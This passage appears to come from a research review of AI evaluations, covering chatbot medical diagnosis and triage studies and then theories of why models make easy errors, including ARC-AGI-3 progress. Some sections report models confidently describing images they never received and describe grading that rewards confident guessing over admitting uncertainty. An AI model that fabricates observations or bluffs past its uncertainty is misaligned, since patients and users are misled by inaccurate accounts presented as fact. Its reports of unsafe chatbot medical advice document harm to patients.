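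Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.69, so the amount of information obtained statistically explains about half of the variation in scores (0.69² is 0.48). This may be partly because stronger models are better at both asking questions and reasoning. The models also scored an average of 23 percentage points higher at naming the most likely diagnosis than at weighing the alternatives.

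### Reading scans

In 2025, general-purpose models were far behind specialists on difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 cases that an expert should be able to diagnose from the image. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The cases were deliberately hard, and newer models have improved at some visual tasks, so the gap on ordinary scans today may be smaller.

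*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested AI systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On a set of 200 questions, half with the answer yes, radiologists were more accurate than every AI system. Even the systems that used the image raised more false alarms. Their specificity, the share of "no" cases they answered correctly, was 14 to 35 percentage points below that of two radiologists.

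The balance matters because a system can score well on a lopsided test without using the images. If 90 of 100 X-rays show the disease in question, a system that always answers yes scores 90%. LLaVA-Med-7B, a small medical model, answered 197 of the 200 balanced questions, all with yes. A model that received only the text answered yes to 176.

The study also tested whether correct answers changed when the abnormality on the X-ray was covered. For the multimodal systems that used the image, between 20.5% and 27.7% of correct answers changed. This range falls between the figures for the two radiologists, 13.3% and 38.4%. Other parts of an X-ray often contain clues, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a system ignored the picture.

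*MIRAGE* (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying any, in 20 categories that included medicine. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. If a scan fails to upload, a doctor or patient may therefore get a plausible reading of an image the model never received.

Models can also miss part of what a scan shows. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real patients' cases and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first abnormality. Radiologists make the same mistake, which they call satisfaction of search. The wrong answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. The researchers chose unusual cases on which models fail, so their results can't show how often this happens in routine work.

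### What happened when 1,298 people asked for help

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care.

Bean and colleagues tested whether this helps, in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best of five actions for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

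The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in up to two scenarios, then chose an action and named the conditions behind that choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

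Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where correct answers were lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
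| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used models, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. It was also more likely to name a serious condition that needed to be ruled out.

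The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, whether or not they had a model.

In the study, these models were no better than the alternatives available to people in the UK, which include a good free website. The models might help more where people have nothing similar. The participants were also healthy people reading a description, and someone in real pain might ask more questions or be too distressed to ask any.

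### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

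Doctors expect that patients may not know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. Some participants made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In another two, a model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

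The second loss was larger. Models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants included one in their final answer, so at least half of the correct suggestions were left out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

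The most alarming example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The two messages were very similar, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. That is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, which was some reason to treat the second message as more urgent. The advice to the first participant was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and one question about how the headache started would have revealed that it was sudden. Chance may also have played a part, but measuring how much would require sending each message many times, as in the repeated tests described earlier.

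### Why exam scores did not predict this

Bean and colleagues compared users' results with the models' scores on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' performance.

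The exam leaves out the two steps at which participants and models lost the right answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first the preformulation gap. Before a model sees an exam question, someone has already turned a patient's vague or misleading complaint into a well-defined medical problem. A typical exam case gives the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and examination findings, while a real patient may type only "How do I get rid of my headache?" The exam also doesn't test the second step, which is what a worried person understands from the model's answer and does next.

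In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji points out that doctors train specifically to reach a diagnosis from incomplete and disorganised information. He thinks patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

Simulated patients were poor substitutes for human participants. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of the real participants.

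### Unsafe answers to ordinary questions

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) examines what chatbots say when a patient types only a short question. The researchers put 222 questions, based on common internet searches, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Physicians then rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

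The share of answers that fell below the standard of a qualified doctor's written reply ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share that were unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who followed them, ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby, although babies under six months should not have water. To get modelling dough out of a child's ear, it suggested gently shaking the child's head, which could injure an infant. For crusted eyelashes, Llama recommended tea tree oil, which can damage the eye.

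The chatbots' most common fault was not asking for information that would have changed the answer. All four did badly on how to handle bleeding in pregnancy, for example, because the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. As in the NOHARM study, much of the danger came from what the answers left out.

All four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine of the 222 questions. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened for only about two questions (0.216 × 0.275 × 0.315 × 0.432 × 222). The difference suggests that the chatbots share some weaknesses, but it could also reflect strict grading, because one physician rated all four answers to a given question. The study also did not have doctors answer the same questions, so it does not show how often doctors' answers would be unsafe.

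The questions were more representative than those in tests built from known failures, but Draelos and colleagues chose requests for advice, which carry more risk than requests for general information. They also collected only one reply to each question, in late 2024, so the figures don't show how often a current chatbot would give unsafe advice.

### Patients who are sure they know what is wrong

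Patients may also have a mistaken idea about their illness and describe their symptoms to fit it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 licensing-exam cases. GPT-4o mini played a patient who believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that supported it, and mentioned the others but played them down. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

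| Model | Neutral patient | Mistaken patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing when the patient had a mistaken belief. The two strongest models lost much less accuracy, which suggests that current models would be harder to mislead this way. More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, but with three wrong options, a third would match by chance. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the belief misled the models, because the medical facts were the same with and without it.

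Lowering the model's temperature and instructing it to watch for bias did not reliably help. Having a second model, o1-mini, make the diagnosis from the finished conversation raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to separating conversation from diagnosis, but some of it may come from o1-mini being better at reasoning.

The simulated patient was more stubborn than most real patients and could recite test results in detail. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the study by Bean and colleagues, so these effects may differ in size in real consultations.

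### Do newer models change the picture?

All the models in the three studies of patients date from 2024 or earlier. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of Bean's co-authors answers the objection that the models are old by pointing to tests of newer ones, which suggest that the same problems remain.

The best-known of those tests examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the service. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the service underestimated the urgency in 52% of emergencies and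 overestimated it in 65% of non-urgent cases.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the emergency figure came from only four cases, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 64 replies in total, and 33 of those recommended too little urgency. ChatGPT Health got three of the four basic versions right.

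In the original test, the service had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other recent models. With the original instructions, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency for 81.8% of all 60 cases, but chose too low a level in 17% of replies to the four emergencies. When the models could answer the emergencies in their own words, the share of replies scored as too low rose to 50%. Every reply in that 50% told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "now".

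In a separate experiment with an asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 replies when it answered in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. An error rate that depends this much on the answer format is a poor measure of how often patients get bad advice. But same-day care is too slow for some emergencies, so the scoring doesn't account for all of the errors.

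HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a broader comparison of ChatGPT versions, with a total of 9,900 assessments. The best version chose correctly between emergency care, a medical appointment and self-treatment 74% of the time, and accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4.

None of these tests involved real users. They show that newer models can still misjudge urgency, but they don't show whether people now give the models more information or take more notice of correct advice. A registered trial listed by Syfrah could help answer this. Each participant reads one of 48 short cases, guesses the cause and the care needed, and then revises those answers using either DeepSeek or a search engine.

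### Models in working clinics

A model that asks questions can do well with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system designed for medical conversations, at a US academic primary-care practice. AMIE took patients' histories by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the doctors, although AMIE had no access to medical records.

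Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is limited reassurance because the sample was small. If 3% of chats were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 98 chats had to be stopped. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company.

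Cotte and colleagues found that a consumer AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services, according to a summary by Xi (2026) in the medical news service 2 Minute Medicine. However, a dedicated symptom checker may work quite differently from a general-purpose chatbot.

The most informative study of a deployed model took place in Kenya, where Penda Health runs a network of primary-care clinics. Clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide most of the care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect.

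*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an AI decision support tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients fared better. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

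Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not significant. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of those in the other group.

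The tool did improve the clinicians' work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the tool's most serious warnings. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool.

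Several factors may explain why better decisions on paper did not clearly improve patients' health. Only about 2% of treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards. Clinicians fully followed the advice attached to serious warnings less than a fifth of the time. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible, with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

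## Why do easy errors persist, and do they fade as models improve?

A weakness can fade within months once researchers turn it into a well-known test, but they keep finding others with new tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why models make basic mistakes. Several can be true at once, and each fits some mistakes much better than others.

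### Companies train what they can check

After a model has learned to predict text, companies improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works best where a program can check the result, as with code that has to pass tests or a mathematics problem with one known answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and training includes exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

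If models improve most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, they should be strongest at programming and mathematics and weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI all found roughly that pattern. But ease of checking doesn't explain why models miscount mugs, since a program could draw a million tables with a known number of mugs on each. The ActiveVision puzzles were also easy to check, yet Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks.

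The explanation therefore has to include money. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that gathering knowledge and building automatic checkers is expensive, and predicts that companies will start where the investment pays off. Far more customers will pay for working software than for a model that is better at counting mugs. On this account, an easy error lasts until someone thinks it is worth fixing, and then disappears fairly quickly.

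### What the training data leave out

A model can also be bad at an everyday skill because its training data contain few examples of it. People seldom write down what everyone can see, and photographs show some cases more often than others. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested models on reading instruments such as clocks and ammeters, and found that many tended to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock showed. This is probably because advertisements often show clocks at 10:10, where the hands look attractive.

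If thin coverage causes a model's errors, they should lean towards whatever is common in its training data, as they do here, and adding the missing examples should help. Outsiders can rarely test this on a commercial model because they don't know what the company trained it on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a model on data he had generated himself.

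Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until all 15 are in order. Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 symbols and each move as the number of the tile that slides, with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. He solved a million random boards with an ordinary algorithm, then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, only to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

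On 3,000 new random boards, the model failed only twice. In 2,996 cases it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

This happens because random boards are almost never close to solved. Of the 10,461,394,944,000 possible boards, only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would contain, on average, a third of one such board. The chance that they included the solved board or either of the two boards one move away is about one in 3.5 million. An ordinary test misses the gap for the same reason, since 3,000 random boards have only about a 0.1% chance of including even one within 20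 moves of the solution.

Nearly solved boards appeared a million times in the model's training data, since every solution in it passes through one just before the last move. But each time, the model only had to continue a solution already under way. It had probably never had to start from such a board, and it seems to have learned to carry out the algorithm's routine without learning the routine's purpose.

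A large model's training data are far more varied than those of Bhatia's network and include plenty of easy questions. Unlike that network, a large model can also reason in writing before it answers or write a program to search for a solution, and its makers can correct faults that users report. Bhatia's experiment shows that gaps in the data are enough to make a network nearly perfect on hard cases and hopeless on the easiest ones, but it can't show how many of ChatGPT's or Claude's mistakes have this cause.

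### Methods that are only nearly right

Even with plenty of examples, a model may learn a method that works on most inputs but fails on some. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a clear case. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough that acting on it still worked. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking targets and never recovered.

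Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied half-right methods in small networks with about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). The task has two layers, and both are simple enough to calculate the correct answer for every input:

1. Each board has four weights spread over five slots. The lower layer is the total weight in each slot.
2. Only the first slot matters for the prediction. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral".
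3. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone.
4. The switch sets the odds for the next board. When it is off, they are 50% low, 25% neutral and 25% high. When it is on, they are 25%, 25% and 50%.

The network receives one board at a time and has to predict the odds for the next. In the basic version, its input doesn't include the totals or the position of the switch, so it has to retain information from earlier boards as well as add. For example, the same board, with 13 in the first slot, can appear with the switch on or off. The switch is on if that slot held 36 on the previous board and off if it held 8.

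The network's predictions were almost perfect on average, with an error less than one-thirtieth of the study's pass mark. On some specially constructed sequences, however, they were wrong by about 25 percentage points, the full difference between the two sets of odds. On those sequences, the network did about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position.

Tsiokos then tested what the network had learned about the totals with a probe, a simple classifier used to read a value from a network's internal numbers. The probe read the first slot's total correctly on 97% to 98% of boards, but the other four slots' totals on only 5% to 10%, less than before training. The network had learned only the part of the addition needed for the prediction, and only roughly. Three later networks put 473 boards in the wrong category, and 433 of those had totals at or next to a cutoff (11 to 13, or 23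 to 25). Only 3.8% of all boards have totals that close to a cutoff, and a rough estimate of the total is enough to categorize the rest.

Training on extra boards at the cutoffs did not consistently fix the errors. Other changes helped more, as these counts of wrongly categorised boards show. Each cell gives the results of three training runs from different random starts.

| Change | Before | After |
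|---|---|---|
| Train on the exact odds instead of one random outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the network's own learned totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals as separate categories instead of as numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

The networks in the second row could already work out most of the totals when trained to report them, but the part that made the prediction didn't fully use them. Further training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that added correctly in all 1,555 possible cases and gave it one update aimed only at improving the prediction. In the three runs, it then added correctly in 393, 5 and 518 cases. A new version of a large model could lose an old skill in a similar way, although nobody has shown that this is why such losses happen.

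These results come from tiny networks, a single family of tasks and three runs per condition. Tsiokos tried to diagnose 42 failures on selected sequences and found no cause for 19 of them. Tsiokos also developed the theory that inspired the task, and describes applying the theory to larger systems as "a test to run". That test would be difficult because researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a large model needs in order to read a clock or follow a rope, so they can't check each one.

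### Guessing earns marks

Most tests give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure still gains, on average, by answering. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and grading of this kind reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance.

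*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* gives the example of an ammeter whose needle pointed to 20 amps. GPT-5 worked out a reading of 26. The smaller GPT-5 Mini was clearly uncertain but guessed 20, which was marked correct.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer loses c marks, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one mark, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three marks, only if it is more than 75% sure.

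If this explanation is right, models will sound sure when they are not. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% regardless of accuracy, though calibration has improved in recent models. They also cite a proof that even a well-calibrated language model must sometimes invent rare facts. Tsiokos points out that this kind of result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from a rule. The number of mugs on a table is not arbitrary in this way, because anyone who looks carefully can count them.

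The guessing explanation therefore fits invented court cases better than misread pictures. Repeating a question helps show whether a model is guessing. GPT-6 Astra probably was when it gave three different counts of the same rings, but the models that misread "cirto" the same way every time probably weren't. Bhatia's puzzle model had almost no uncertainty about its first wrong moves, so rewarding it for expressing uncertainty would have helped little.

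### Easy for whom?

Perhaps these errors look strange only because people judge difficulty by what they find easy. In Bhatia's puzzle, the model's results look erratic if the boards are ranked by the number of moves they need, but predictable if they are ranked by how many similar boards the training data contained. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a related point, calling "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description of systems that are still tied to what they were trained on.

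The number of steps in a visual task may predict a model's failures better than how difficult people find it. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) compared models' accuracy with people's response times on geometric concepts, counting and mental rotation. It attributes the models' failures to weakness at visual work that must be done one step at a time. People can do this work accurately but take longer, so their response times may predict a model's errors better than their accuracy does. This explanation fits the models' poor results on counting. Response time is a less useful predictor in programming, where Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models.

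A better measure of difficulty would make the errors less surprising without making them less frequent. It would also be of limited use to people deciding whether to trust a model with a task, because they usually have only a human sense of what is easy.

### A theorem about uneven training

The idea that training improves some skills at the expense of others also has a mathematical version. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget of updates. Each update improves several abilities by different amounts. An ability's weight, W, is the size of each update multiplied by the ability's share of its effect, added up over the whole of training. Jaggedness, J, is the variance of the abilities' total gains. Their main result is

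J ≥ α² × Var(W) − K

where Var(W) is the variance of the weights and K is a correction that becomes negligible when the updates are small. In other words, the more unevenly training spreads its effort, the more uneven the model must become. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each ability changes smoothly as the model's parameters change.
- No update pushes any of the abilities backwards.
- One unit of weight always buys a gain of between α and β, with the same two limits for every ability.

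A second theorem shows that giving more weight to one ability within a fixed budget lowers the minimum gain guaranteed for the others, unless improving one also improves the others.

The proof of the main result shows that each ability must gain at least a certain amount, then treats this as a minimum for the differences between abilities, which doesn't follow. Suppose training first puts two units of weight into arithmetic, at one point per unit, and later puts one unit into counting, at two points per unit. Both abilities gain two points, so J is zero, but with α = 1 and small updates, the formula gives a minimum J of about 0.25. The result does hold if a unit of weight always produces the same gain, but then the conclusion does little more than restate the assumption.

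The second assumption is also doubtful, because one update in Tsiokos's experiment badly damaged a skill the network already had. J also depends on the units used to measure each ability. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but others could test their predictions. One is that uneven effort early in training will predict later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that making a model bigger without broadening its training goals will improve it overall but leave it uneven.

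### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case of an easy task that models learned to do. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys or a pointer and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation used only games that at least two of them finished. That is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games.

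The percentage score measures efficiency, not the share of games solved. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure comes from a middling performer among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth only one-fifteenth of the total.

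This scoring makes progress look more sudden than it was. The best score in March was 0.5%, which a model would get by matching people on the first level of about one game in 13 and finishing no other levels. A model that completed every level but used four times as many actions as a person would score 6%, and becoming four times as efficient would raise its score to 100%.

The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July figures come from The Decoder and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The November figures are ARC Prize's, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also reports the 100% figure.

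| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model can access. In July, OpenAI found that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old moves. These changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

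By September, the standard setup let a model carry forward notes of its choice, while the adapted one also preserved its hidden reasoning. With the same amount of reasoning per move (the "high" setting), GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Much of its apparent weakness at learning games therefore came from the standard setup discarding its earlier reasoning. The adapted setup gives no hints about the games and is closer to how OpenAI's own products work. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different companies if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

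Better memory can't account for the whole rise, because scores in the standard setup also went from under 1% to 70.3%. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in the same setup in November.

### Reading clocks

There is less evidence on clocks. In 2025, many models still answered "10:10" regardless of the time shown. In Stanford HAI's 2026 index, the best model scored 50.1% on reading clocks, far below people's scores.

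By October 2026, researchers trusted models enough to use them to read clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) studied clock pictures made by image generators. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model examined every picture separately, without knowing what time it was supposed to show. The researchers asked the models where the shorter and longer hands pointed instead of asking for the time. This splits the job into two simpler readings and may make it harder for the models to fall back on a familiar answer.

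Using models in this way shows that the researchers trusted them, but does not measure how accurate they were. The researchers accepted a classification when both models agreed on it, so they would have missed any error the two models shared. A shared tendency to read clocks as 10:10 would be a particular problem, because it would make the generators look more biased than they were.

The same study found that image generators still tend to draw clocks at 10:10. Asking for a different time in words only reduced this tendency, but supplying a reference picture overcame it. Models may have become better at reading clocks, but the skew in the photographs still seems to affect how they draw them.

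### General improvement or a series of repairs?

The best argument that models have improved in general is that the ARC-AGI-3 games were new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it designed the private ones to be harder and unlike the public ones. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and created its own shorthand for planning moves. According to OpenAI, it also set records in computer use and solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

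Newer models have also done better than older ones on tests released after both. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra traced lines far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might have trained Astra on earlier tracing tests, but not on those questions. Ou reports in Epoch AI's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

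Predictions of a permanent barrier have also held up poorly. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described research suggesting a hard limit on language models' ability to solve problems with many dependent steps. Language models now complete programming jobs that take a skilled person more than a day.

The evidence that easy errors can be repaired comes from the two earlier ARC tests, which used static grid puzzles. In the annual contest, the winning entry scored about 20% on the first test in 2020, and the best entry reached 53.5% in 2024. On the second test, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Commercial models also improved, but perhaps partly because their training included ARC puzzles. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said that the training data for o3-preview, an early reasoning model, included 75% of the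 first test's dataset.

While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct codes for those colours in ARC puzzles, though the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that developers had trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The third ARC test used games instead of static puzzles, and the leading models scored under 1% when it came out.

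Companies could have used the same method on imitation games after March. ARC Prize tries to discount such training but can't see what the companies do. An entry in its contest shows how much specialised work can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the contest around an openly available Chinese model. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and no training on the test games themselves. Frieder credits many design choices rather than any single one.

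OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra also show uneven gains. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 55 points, while the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and ARC's squared scoring inflates large gains, but the contrast is what one would expect if a well-known weakness had received special attention.

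*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay by Kaj Sotala about models from early 2025, takes the repair view furthest. Sotala was certain that training would fix every simple failure on his list, but he was troubled that all the models' other training had not already fixed them. In the version read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), he adds that later success on his examples would be "zero evidence" of progress towards general intelligence.

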